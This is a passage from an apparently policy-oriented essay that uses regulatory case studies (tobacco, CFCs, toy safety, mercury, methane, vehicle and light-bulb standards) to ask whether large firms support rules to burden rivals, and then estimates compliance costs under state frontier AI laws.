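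Large companies did not necessarily benefit from the GDPR. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Frey and Presidente estimated that it reduced the profits of companies operating in the EU by 8 percent on average. Tech Monitor reported their figures for information technology, where profits fell by 4.6 percent at large companies and about 12 percent at small ones. The large companies became stronger relative to small competitors but still earned less on average than they would have without the law, so they had no financial reason to support it.

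### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

Cigarette makers resisted federal regulation for decades, but around 2000 the largest of them, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, began to ask for it. The company wanted Congress to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. It negotiated the terms of a bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking group that was, in Yandle's terms, the Baptist to Philip Morris's bootlegger.

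Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The act restricted advertising, prohibited descriptions such as "light" and "mild", and banned flavoured cigarettes except menthol. Companies also had to get FDA authorisation before selling products that had not been on the market in February 2007.

R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next-largest cigarette makers, fought the bill. Macedoni and Weinberger recount that critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They present the case as an example of fixed costs, because Philip Morris could pay for testing and reporting more easily than makers of discount brands. The advertising limits also favored Philip Morris, because smokers already knew Marlboro and a smaller brand that could not advertise would find it hard to win them over. However, some of the act's costs fell mainly on Philip Morris. The industry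 funds the FDA's tobacco work through fees based on market share, so Philip Morris, with about half the market, pays about half of the cigarette makers' fees.

Philip Morris did not gain the predicted monopoly. It had about half of US cigarette sales in 2009 and still had about half ten years later, before losing some share to cheaper brands. Its share might have fallen sooner without the law. R.J. Reynolds's parent company bought Lorillard in 2015, which left Philip Morris with a larger main competitor.

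The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to 14 percent in 2019. It is hard to say how much the act contributed, because smoking had been falling for decades, Congress also raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack in 2009, and many smokers switched to e-cigarettes later in the decade. Tobacco companies challenged one of the act's most visible measures, graphic warnings on packs, and it was still in litigation more than ten years later.

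Philip Morris had other reasons to want regulation, all compatible with wanting to protect Marlboro. It faced expensive lawsuits and had a very poor reputation, and internal documents released through litigation show that its managers hoped regulation would help it regain legitimacy. It also wanted a legal way to market products as less harmful than cigarettes, which the act provides.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

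DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Scientists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont helped lead the American industry's opposition to further restrictions in the early 1980s, then accepted the idea of international limits in 1986. In September 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century.

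On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the scientific evidence did not justify dramatic reductions in CFCs. Eleven days later, an international scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the Northern Hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs and called for a worldwide phase-out.

European producers such as Britain's ICI, backed by their governments, had resisted deep cuts in CFCs during the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers that used CFCs had warned about the cost of replacing them. Resistance weakened as the evidence against CFCs accumulated. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

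DuPont had a commercial reason to want a ban. CFCs were cheap and many companies could make them. The substitutes were more expensive, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were available. DuPont had a large research programme on substitutes and could expect to do well in the new market. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, which limited what it could lose.

The ban did not give DuPont the replacement market to itself. ICI and other producers developed the main new refrigerant at about the same time. DuPont remained a leading supplier, but many former CFC customers switched to products from outside the CFC industry, such as water-based cleaners for electronics. The public benefited much more. CFC production has almost ended, and a 2022 scientific assessment backed by the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over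 most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The timing is hard to explain by competition alone. DuPont's costs and its lead over its rivals cannot have changed much between 4 and 24 March, but the scientific evidence changed. DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful, and breaking the promise would have damaged its reputation and could have exposed it to lawsuits. Its commercial position probably made the promise easier to keep. DuPont had invested in certain transitional substitutes that did less damage to the ozone layer, and it planned to sell them. While it supported strict rules on CFCs, it argued that these substitutes should stay legal for decades.

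### Mattel and the toy-testing law of 2008

In 2007 Mattel, then the world's largest toy company, recalled around 2 million Chinese-made toys because of lead paint. The United States had restricted lead paint on toys since 1978, but nobody had caught the violation before the toys reached shops. That September the country's largest toy makers, through their trade association, asked the federal government to make safety testing mandatory.

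Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act at the end of July 2008 with almost no opposition. Mattel, whose recalls had done much to prompt the law, lobbied on the bill. The act lowered the permitted levels of lead, restricted several chemicals in plastics and required independent laboratories to test children's products. But it allows a manufacturer's own laboratory to do the tests if the regulator is satisfied that management cannot influence the results. In 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's laboratories, which allowed the company to test its own toys.

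Small toy makers had to pay outside laboratories, often hundreds of dollars or more for each product. A $1,000 test adds $10 to the cost of each toy if a workshop makes 100, but one cent if a factory makes 100,000. Some small companies, including the German wooden-toy maker Selecta, stopped selling in the United States. Most small makers did not organise until after the law had passed. They founded the Handmade Toy Alliance in late 2008, and second-hand shops and libraries joined them in demanding changes.

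Their campaign had some success. In early 2009 the regulator suspended many of the testing requirements. In 2011 Congress exempted companies with no more than $1 million in yearly sales from some outside tests for products they made in small numbers. The exemption did not cover tests for lead paint. These changes shrank whatever advantage Mattel had gained over the smallest makers. The outcome fits Stigler's observation that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

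Mattel's worldwide sales then fell from about $5.9 billion in 2008 to about $4.9 billion in 2017, and by then Lego had overtaken it. The law may have protected Mattel from some small competitors, but Lego could afford the tests just as easily.

Children probably became safer. The regulator counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year and 34 in 2011, and recalls for lead fell from 19 to 4. Mattel and other large companies had also tightened their own checks after 2007, so the improvement was not all due to the law.

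Mattel would have had an obvious reason to support mandatory testing even if it had no small competitors. Parents had lost confidence in toys, and a government requirement was more convincing than a promise from a company that had sold toys with lead paint. Testing in its own laboratories also saved Mattel money, whatever the tests cost other firms. The case fits the explanation that large firms support rules to influence their details at least as well as the explanation that they do so to raise rivals' costs.

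### How often large firms oppose rules

These cases are well known partly because they are surprising. Few people write case studies about a tobacco company that lobbies against a tobacco law. The three companies also backed rules that became law. Alcoa's support for the 2009 climate bill is less famous, perhaps because the bill failed. Each company spoke up when new rules already looked likely, so it may have been choosing between a rule it could influence and one it could not.

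Data on ordinary lobbying show more opposition. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024) estimated that firms spent an average of $277,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $185,000 lobbying for it. It also found that firms had recently tried to camouflage their climate lobbying, which makes their positions harder to identify. Too few lobbying reports state a position to give a reliable rate of support across all subjects.

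The most useful figures come from Singla, who classified companies' comments on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2018 as supportive or opposed. Large firms opposed rules that applied only to them 64.5 percent of the time, but supported rules that also affected small firms 81 percent of the time. Singla also compared each company's positions on different rules and found more support for those that cost small firms more. A comment can support a rule in general and still ask for changes that would weaken it, so the 81 percent may overstate large firms' support for the rules as written.

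We would expect the gap between the two figures if large firms care about their rivals' costs, although they may also object to rules that single them out. The tobacco and toy-testing laws both applied to small competitors. The state AI laws reserve their heaviest duties for the largest developers, so those duties are more like the rules that large firms opposed about two-thirds of the time.

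## Do companies that have paid to comply defend a rule when it is attacked?

Philip Morris and DuPont asked for rules that did not yet exist. Companies face a different choice once a rule is in force, because they have already bought equipment and changed their plans to comply. In the entry example, an incumbent that had opposed a rule later defended it, and the only change was that it had already paid to prepare. Real companies were in that position between 2018 and 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to weaken several environmental rules that they had already obeyed or prepared for.

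### How a law can produce its own supporters

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews research on policy feedback, the ways in which laws shape later politics. Laws often create benefits, which Pierson calls "spoils", that give their recipients a reason to organise. American veterans of the Civil War, for example, formed a powerful lobby after Congress made their pensions more generous.

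The process Pierson calls lock-in is more relevant to companies that pay to comply with a rule, since they don't receive payments from it as pensioners do from a pension law. A law leads people to make commitments that are hard to undo, such as buying equipment or learning a skill, and other people then make plans that depend on those commitments. Changing the law would disrupt all of them, so a politician who might once have chosen a different policy now finds the change too disruptive.

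Pierson's example is Social Security, the American public pension, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If the government switched to private savings, one generation of workers would have to both pay for their parents' retirement and save for their own. President Reagan could not overcome this problem. Britain's earnings-related pension was much less developed, so Margaret Thatcher's government could shift people towards private pensions.

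Social Security is protected by the new costs that changing it would impose, not by the money workers have already paid in. Similarly, a power company that has installed a pollution filter may defend a rule because repeal could make the filter less valuable.

Pierson borrowed his conditions for lock-in from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. Lock-in is likely where set-up costs are large, people improve with practice, each person gains from doing what others do, and people expect the arrangement to last. The final condition makes lock-in fragile at the beginning, because a company that expects a law to disappear will put off investing and so have little investment to defend.

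Laws can also lead companies to organise against them. In the early 1970s Congress passed environmental and safety laws that covered many industries. Executives who had lobbied separately realised they had a common interest and founded or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

Pierson complained that scholars could easily illustrate these effects but did not know how common they were. This is hard to measure partly because nobody proposes to repeal a law when lock-in is strongest. Any study of rules that came under attack, including the cases below, therefore leaves out the most secure rules.

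### When laws last and when they erode

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied reforms that served the general public but had no powerful interest group behind them when they passed, which makes them a hard test for this theory. Most of them later eroded, often without a formal repeal. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes one such process, "smothering", in which a reform stays formally in place while new policies defeat its purpose.

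In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik described what makes a law durable. It should build a coalition with a stake in its survival, and encourage businesses or consumers to make hard-to-reverse investments in the expectation that the law will continue. It should also divide its opponents and weaken the institutions that support them.

Airline deregulation in 1978 met all of these conditions. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected airlines from competition. New airlines entered, existing ones invested in new route networks, and some of the carriers that had gained most from the old system went bankrupt. Few of the remaining companies could have profited from bringing the old system back.

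The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but left Congress's procedures for writing tax bills as they were. Lobbyists went back to the same committees and won new breaks. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, use the case to show what happens when reformers leave their opponents' institutions intact. They give several other reasons why feedback fails:

- The law offers its supporters too little, or offers it too late.
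- It passes by a narrow or partisan margin, so companies doubt that it will last and don't adapt to it.
- Its supporters fail to repair defects that appear after it passes.
- Opponents persuade the public that it does not work, or the government lacks the capacity to carry it out.

They add that a law whose benefits are spread thinly across the public can still gain organised defenders if it creates paid work for service providers, as the Illinois law may do for auditors.

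New laws are the most vulnerable to repeal or major change. Patashnik cites research on federal programmes which found that, in each of its first ten years, a programme had a 1 percent chance of being terminated and a 4 to 5 percent chance of being either terminated or significantly changed. The risk begins to fall after about a decade. The research covers spending programmes, whose beneficiaries receive money, so a regulation that mostly imposes costs may well be less secure.

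### Mercury from power plants

The Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limit mercury and other toxic pollution from coal- and oil-fired power plants, best fit Patashnik's conditions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued them under President Obama, and they took effect in 2012. Power companies fought them in court and in 2015 persuaded the Supreme Court that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate. By then most companies had installed the equipment needed to comply or closed the plants that needed it.

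In 2018 the Trump administration reconsidered whether the mercury rule had been justified. On 10 July the Edison Electric Institute (2018), which represents investor-owned utilities, the association of rural electric cooperatives and other groups wrote to the EPA, asking it to leave the rule "in place and effective". According to Daily Energy Insider, they estimated that the industry had already invested more than $18 billion to comply, not counting the expense of running the equipment. The industry had earlier fought the same standards in court, as E&E News noted in *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule*.

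The main opponents were coal producers, which had not paid for equipment to comply with the rule and had lost sales as power plants closed. Bloomberg Law's *Murray Energy, Power Industry Divided Over Keeping EPA Mercury Rule* (2018) reported that Murray Energy, the country's largest underground coal mining company, wanted the EPA to rescind the rule completely. Murray went bankrupt in 2019, but the coal industry kept its influence. Andrew Wheeler, who by then ran the EPA, had once been Murray's lobbyist.

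In 2020 the EPA compromised by withdrawing its finding that it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate power plants' emissions while keeping the limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported shortly beforehand that unions, business groups and utilities opposed withdrawing the finding. The withdrawal made the limits easier to attack, and a coal company soon sued to overturn them. President Biden's EPA restored the finding in 2023.

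In 2024 the EPA also tightened the rule, cutting the limit on soot-like particles, which carry toxic metals, by two-thirds for existing coal plants and requiring continuous monitoring. It added a requirement for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal (Hart-Curran, 2026, *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*). The rural cooperatives' association, which had signed the 2018 letter, challenged the new limits in court.

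The second Trump administration first exempted nearly a third of the country's coal plants from the 2024 changes (Mealey's, *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo*, 2026), then repealed the changes for all plants in February 2026. The EPA (2026) expects the repeal to save $670 million in compliance costs. The repeal again left the 2012 limits in place. The agency called them "highly effective, and robust" (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Loosens Biden Mercury Emission Limits for Coal Plants*, 2026).

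So an administration hostile to environmental regulation twice kept the limits that companies had paid to meet, and removed the additional ones before most companies had to meet them, as feedback theory predicts. The first decision also has a legal explanation. A federal court had ruled in 2008 that the EPA could not stop regulating these plants without first making a demanding set of findings about their risks, and in 2020 the agency did not try to make them. The utilities' request and the law were both reasons to keep the limits, and it is impossible to say which mattered more.

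### Methane from oil and gas wells

In 2016 the EPA required companies to find and repair leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, at new and modified oil and gas wells. In August 2019 the agency proposed removing its methane limits. Smaller producers generally welcomed the proposal, while larger ones such as BP generally objected, according to Ensia (2019), an environmental magazine. ExxonMobil and Shell had also urged the agency to keep regulating methane. The American Petroleum Institute, the trade association to which all three companies belonged, supported the rollback.

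This looks like a case of raising rivals' costs. An inspection is largely a fixed cost for each well, so the rule is a heavier burden on the old, low-producing wells that many small companies own. But oil sells at a world price, and closing some small American wells would hardly change it. The large producers could therefore gain only a little from higher prices, much less than the dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's model.

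BP's American president, Susan Dio, gave a simpler reason: a company can sell the gas it keeps in its pipes. Large producers also promoted natural gas as a cleaner fuel than coal, and leaks weaken that claim because methane traps so much heat. Neither reason depends on how much the companies had already spent. Repairing leaks also costs far less than rebuilding a coal plant's pollution controls.

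The EPA removed the methane limits in August 2020. The defeat did BP little harm, because it could continue to repair its own leaks. In 2021 BP and Shell supported a resolution in Congress to cancel the rollback, and it passed with a few Republican votes. By then the American Petroleum Institute had also accepted federal regulation of methane.

### Vehicle emissions

Carmakers helped start the attack on the Obama administration's fuel economy and greenhouse gas standards for the years up to 2025. Early in 2017 they asked the new administration to reopen the rules because they wanted the standards to rise more slowly. The administration instead proposed to freeze them at about 37 miles per gallon, below the existing target of 54.5. California, which has special authority under federal law to set its own vehicle standards, said it would enforce the stricter target, and other states planned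 to follow it.

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut their new vehicles' emissions by 3.7 percent a year nationwide. Volvo joined later. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in a lawsuit over California's authority.

All of these companies had invested in more efficient vehicles. Karapin and Vogel's *Federal Climate Policy Successes* lists turbocharged engines, lighter materials and systems that switch the engine off when a car stops. Past investment therefore does not explain which side each company chose. Neither does a simple wish to burden less efficient rivals, since Toyota had sold more hybrid cars than anyone else and would have been well placed to benefit from a strict rule.

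The companies that joined California feared a long legal battle that might split the country into two car markets, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Ensia. An agreement with the state gave them one set of targets whoever won in court. The companies on the other side also wanted a single national standard, but expected to get it from the federal government. General Motors left the lawsuit a few weeks after Biden won the 2020 election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler's successor followed in early 2021.

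Supporting the stricter rule carried a legal risk. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the first four companies in 2019, on the theory that they had agreed among themselves to limit competition. It closed the case five months later without taking action.

In 2020 the administration required yearly improvements of 1.5 percent, down from the 5 percent Obama's rules had required. Karapin and Vogel argue that the agreement with California weakened the effort to freeze the standards. The five companies had also bound themselves to faster improvements, so the rollback had less effect on the cars people could buy.

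Five years later the industry behaved differently. California had by then decided to end most sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and carmakers were selling fewer electric cars than they had planned. In 2025 the industry's main trade association, whose members include Ford and Honda, lobbied Congress to cancel California's permission to enforce that requirement, and Congress did. When the EPA proposed to abolish federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, Tesla asked it to keep them. Tesla sells only electric cars and earns large sums by selling regulatory credits to rivals that miss their targets, which makes it the clearest example in these cases of a company with a competitive reason to defend a rule.

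### Light bulbs

The light bulb companies that had to comply with efficiency rules supported the rollback. A 2007 law set standards that traditional incandescent bulbs could not meet, and allowed for a stricter minimum from 2020. Shortly before Obama left office, the Department of Energy extended the coverage to many decorative and specialised bulbs. In September 2019 the Trump administration cancelled the extension, and in December it declined to apply the stricter minimum to ordinary bulbs.

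The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, which represents bulb makers, welcomed the September decision. According to Ensia, the association had spent $5 million since 2017 lobbying federal lawmakers to loosen the rules. The rules' defenders included dozens of electric utilities, which did not make bulbs and would not pay to comply. The utilities told the department that efficient bulbs reduced how much infrastructure they had to build. Among them was Xcel Energy, which had once campaigned for Colorado's stricter renewable energy requirement.

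The bulb makers had taken the opposite position eight years earlier, in 2011, when House Republicans tried to repeal the 2007 standards before they took effect. The same association opposed the repeal because its members had invested in new products and factories to meet the standards. It also warned that importers could undercut its members with cheap bulbs if the government stopped enforcing the rule. The bill won a majority in the House but not the two-thirds required under the procedure its sponsors had chosen.

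The rural cooperatives did the same with the mercury rule. Each association defended the version of a rule that its members had prepared for, then fought the next, stricter version. Companies that have invested in compliance defend the level of strictness they invested in, rather than regulation in general, and the investment may give them a reason to resist improvements that would make their equipment obsolete.

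### Why turn down a cheaper rule?

A company that refuses relief from a rule must expect to lose something by accepting it, but in these four disputes that was rarely the chance to keep rivals' costs high. By 2018 every power company had complied with the mercury limits, so the rule had no unprepared competitor to hold back. Companies had closed many of the weakest coal plants, and few of those would have reopened after a repeal. The advantage from those closures would have outlasted the rule, as in the version of the entry example where the newcomer never returns.

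**Recovering the investment.** The utilities American Electric Power and Duke Energy told the EPA that they could not recoup what they had spent, according to Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018). For a utility, past spending may be a valid reason to defend a rule rather than a sunk cost mistake, because state regulators often control its prices. A utility recovers the cost of equipment by adding it to customers' bills over many years, and customers can object to paying for equipment that the law no longer requires. The $18 billion was therefore not entirely sunk in the sense used here, since repeal might have put some of the repayment at risk.

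An AI developer sets its own prices, and no regulator has promised that customers will pay for its safety framework. It therefore lacks the strongest financial reason that utilities had to defend the mercury rule.

**Differing state rules.** The power companies also pointed out that states were relying on the mercury equipment in their own air quality plans, so a utility might still have had to run it after a federal repeal. The threat of separate standards was greater for carmakers, because they sell the same models nationwide. Karapin and Vogel found that differing state rules played a major part in persuading carmakers and appliance manufacturers to accept stricter but more uniform federal ones. The desire for uniform rules can also lead a company to support weaker federal rules, as long as they override the states. This motive depends on the states' power to regulate. Carmakers lost much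 of their reason to accommodate California once Congress had shown that it would overrule the state.

A power plant operates for decades, and a carmaker designs its models years before it sells them, so companies in both industries have reason to want predictable rules. The Clean Energy Group, a coalition of power companies, called certainty "critical" when it asked the EPA again to keep the mercury rule. The Edison Electric Institute made the same argument, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *EEI Opposes Elimination of MATS*. Companies say this about almost every regulation, and they risk nothing by saying it. But economists have shown that an unreliable rollback can do real financial harm.

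*Firms' and States' Responses to Laxer Environmental Standards*, a World Bank paper (Cordella and Devarajan, 2019), models an industry over two periods. In the first, the government unexpectedly loosens a limit on carbon emissions. In the second, a new government may restore the original target for total emissions across both periods. If it does, companies must make up for their extra emissions in the first period, so the new limit is stricter than the original one.

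A hypothetical company would produce 100 units a period if nothing limited its emissions. Its profit from producing x units is x − x²/200, so each additional unit earns less than the one before. The table shows what happens if the original limit allows 50 units and the rollback raises this to 75.

| | Output in period 1 | Output in period 2 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit stays | 50 | 50 | 75 |
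| Rollback lasts | 75 | 75 | 94 |
| Next government reverses the rollback | 75 | 25 | 69 |

The company gains 19 units if the rollback lasts and loses 6 if it does not. It loses in the second case because the 25 units it must give up in the second period are worth more than the 25 it gained in the first. If the chance that the rollback will last is less than about one in four, the company would be better off without it.

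Each company would still use the looser limit while it lasted, because one company's restraint barely changes the shortfall the next government has to make up. Cordella and Devarajan conclude that voluntary restraint would break down. However, companies in a large enough state may gain from a stricter state limit even when other states do not follow, which Cordella and Devarajan call the "California effect".

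The vehicle standards followed this pattern to some extent. After the rollback cut the required improvement to 1.5 percent a year, Biden's EPA raised it to about 5 to 10 percent a year for model years 2023 to 2026. The pattern fits other rules less well. Nobody asked bulb makers to compensate for the inefficient bulbs they had sold in the meantime. An AI developer that skips a year of safety reports would not have to write them later. It would see a similar risk only if it expected weak rules to lead to an accident and then a much harsher law.

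Some companies that opposed a rollback would still have preferred a smaller one to none. Tyson Slocum of the watchdog group Public Citizen pointed out at the time that companies which thought the administration had gone too far "still didn't want the Obama rules". The carmakers fit his description, since most had asked for weaker standards two years earlier.

### Did the companies change the outcome?

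| Rule | What the first Trump administration did | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Withdrew the legal finding, kept the limits | 2012 limits still in force; EPA repealed the 2024 additions in February 2026 |
| Methane | Removed the limits in 2020 | Congress restored them in 2021; EPA adopted stricter ones in 2023, then postponed some deadlines to 2027 |
| Vehicles | Cut the yearly improvement from 5 to 1.5 percent | Biden's EPA tightened the limits; EPA repealed federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February 2026 |
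| Light bulbs | Cancelled the wider coverage and the stricter minimum | Biden's Department of Energy restored both in 2022, with full enforcement from 2023 |

The administration went ahead in all four cases, although in the mercury case it left companies' duties unchanged. The rules that it did weaken were strengthened again because Democrats won the presidency and Congress in 2020. BP's support may have helped a few Republicans vote for the methane resolution, but nearly all the votes came from Democrats. The second Trump administration then removed the vehicle limits, when most carmakers no longer wanted to defend the existing ones.

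The mercury limits had the most united defenders. Investor-owned utilities, rural cooperatives and other power companies all asked the EPA to keep them, so the agency could not claim to be helping the industry it regulated. In the methane case, the industry's trade association supported the rollback, and the administration could point to small producers who wanted it. Carmakers were also divided. A government has much less reason to abandon a rollback when a few large companies defend the rule while their competitors attack it.

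Most of the defence was also mild. The utilities sent letters and comments, and in the same 2018 letter they asked for technical changes to the mercury rule. BP published a statement while its trade association argued the opposite. Only the carmakers that signed with California took on an obligation, through a private agreement that would hold even if the federal rule did not. The agreement preserved some of the rule's effect on their cars but did not keep the rule itself in force.

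## Whose costs do the frontier AI laws raise?

The mercury limits applied to small rural cooperatives as well as to the largest utilities. The state AI laws, by contrast, reserve their heaviest duties for very large developers, so supporting them to burden rivals makes sense only if those rivals are already that large or soon will be.

### Who has to comply

California, New York and Illinois use the same two coverage thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an online database of AI laws. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past this threshold, so its duties can begin before the model exists.

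The $500 million threshold applies to a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts only if the companies are under common control. A new laboratory owned by Google would therefore meet the threshold immediately, while one in which Google held a minority stake would have to reach $500 million without Google's revenue.

All three laws reserve their main civil penalties for large developers. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for a smaller frontier developer that neglects its reporting duties. For a company that only just counts as large, the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's amendments cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison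 Foerster.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and that a model trained with less compute can qualify based on its capabilities. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with few customers can have the same basic duties as Google. The fines are also much larger, with a maximum of 3 percent of yearly revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

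Developers rarely disclose how much computing a model took, so an exact list of covered companies is impossible. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are almost certainly above both American thresholds, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon probably are. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the American start-ups Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI all had less than $500 million in revenue in 2025, so none of them was a large developer in 2026, however much computing it used.

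### What compliance costs

No available estimate covers the state laws in their final form. The most detailed, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), estimates the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the European rules for general-purpose models. The Future Society, a non-profit, was arguing for stricter rules at the time, which gave it a reason to underestimate the cost, but several of its assumptions push the estimate up. For example, it used San Francisco salaries and assumed that each model would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second.

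| Computing used in training | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

Computing increases a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost rises by only 72 percent. This is a fixed cost, though a developer pays it again for each new model.

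The percentages in the last column are low partly because the investment includes buying the chips, which a developer can reuse. The Future Society's figures imply a compliance cost of about €1 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. That is 0.22 percent of the estimated investment, but about 1 percent of the roughly $100 million that GPT-4 cost to train.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the hours needed to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Rinehart, who opposed the bill, took the wide range as a sign of how uncertain the costs were. The version he used required regular outside audits and five years of record-keeping. The final law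 has no audit requirement, so complying with it may cost less.

The US Commerce Department made an official estimate for a federal rule, proposed under President Biden, that would have required developers of advanced models to report every quarter. It expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Industry groups replied that this was far too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a payments company, put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year for each company, as Rinehart (2025) recounts in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

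Some estimates are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Germany's statistical office estimated that compliance for a high-risk system would cost about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. These figures are not specific to frontier models, and the percentage does not apply to them. Seventeen percent of the investment in GPT-4 would be €78 million, about 75 times the total The Future Society reached by adding up the cost of each task.

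The estimates omit what New York and Illinois will charge large developers to run the agencies that oversee them, and the cost of the yearly audit that Illinois will require. If New York's office cost $20 million a year and eight developers shared it equally, each would pay $2.5 million. That could easily exceed the cost of writing the documents.

Suppose the state laws cost a large developer a total of $10 million a year, a deliberately high figure. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, so the laws would add less than 1 percent to the cost of one run. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. For a company with half that revenue, $10 million would be 0.02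 percent.

A company that can afford to train a frontier model can therefore afford to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that an organisation's capacity to undergo scrutiny grows with its resources. The larger barriers to entry predate the laws. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) list the high fixed cost of training and the scarcity of computing power, data and talent. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

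The laws also don't require anyone to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. Waiting months for permission could cost a new company far more than the paperwork does.

### Start-ups and companies close to the threshold

Most AI start-ups build products on models that other companies have trained. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that such a company is not a frontier developer under New York's law, even if it hosts the model itself. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model also appears to be exempt, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the start-up has used or intends to use.

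A start-up that uses more than 10^26 operations to train its own model has only the basic duties, though in California an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue. Complying takes a few days' work at a company that has already spent tens of millions of dollars on training. As in the example of the exempt newcomer, a large developer that supports the state laws pays to comply and still faces the same competitor.

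A company approaching $500 million in revenue has more to lose. If it passes that figure in 2026, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text gives a newly qualifying company 90 days before the audit duty begins. A yearly cost of $10 million would be 2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million, compared with 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion. This is the greatest inequality the state laws create among covered developers.

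The cost of complying still seems too small to stop a company from growing. A company would have to turn away customers to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold, and it would save at most $10 million, or 2 percent of its revenue. It would probably save less, because it could comply by copying larger developers' published frameworks. A company that earns its revenue from smaller models can also pass $500 million without coming under the laws.

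### Frontier developers with less safety staff

The laws may raise costs more for some of the largest developers than for others. The Future Society counted only the work that companies would have to add to their existing safety testing, so a developer without an established testing team would pay more. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. xAI published a document about the model the following month. SB 53 would now require xAI to publish its risk assessments by the time it releases a model.

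Hiring five or even fifty more people would not seriously burden xAI, which spends billions of dollars on data centres. A developer can also keep its costs down by promising less in its framework. Fixed costs don't push up a rival's prices, so OpenAI or Anthropic would gain only if the new duties slowed xAI's releases or diverted its best engineers. That is possible if xAI has to build a safety team quickly.

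This is the most plausible way the state laws, as written, could help one company at another's expense. The advantage would not last long, because xAI has to build the team only once.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

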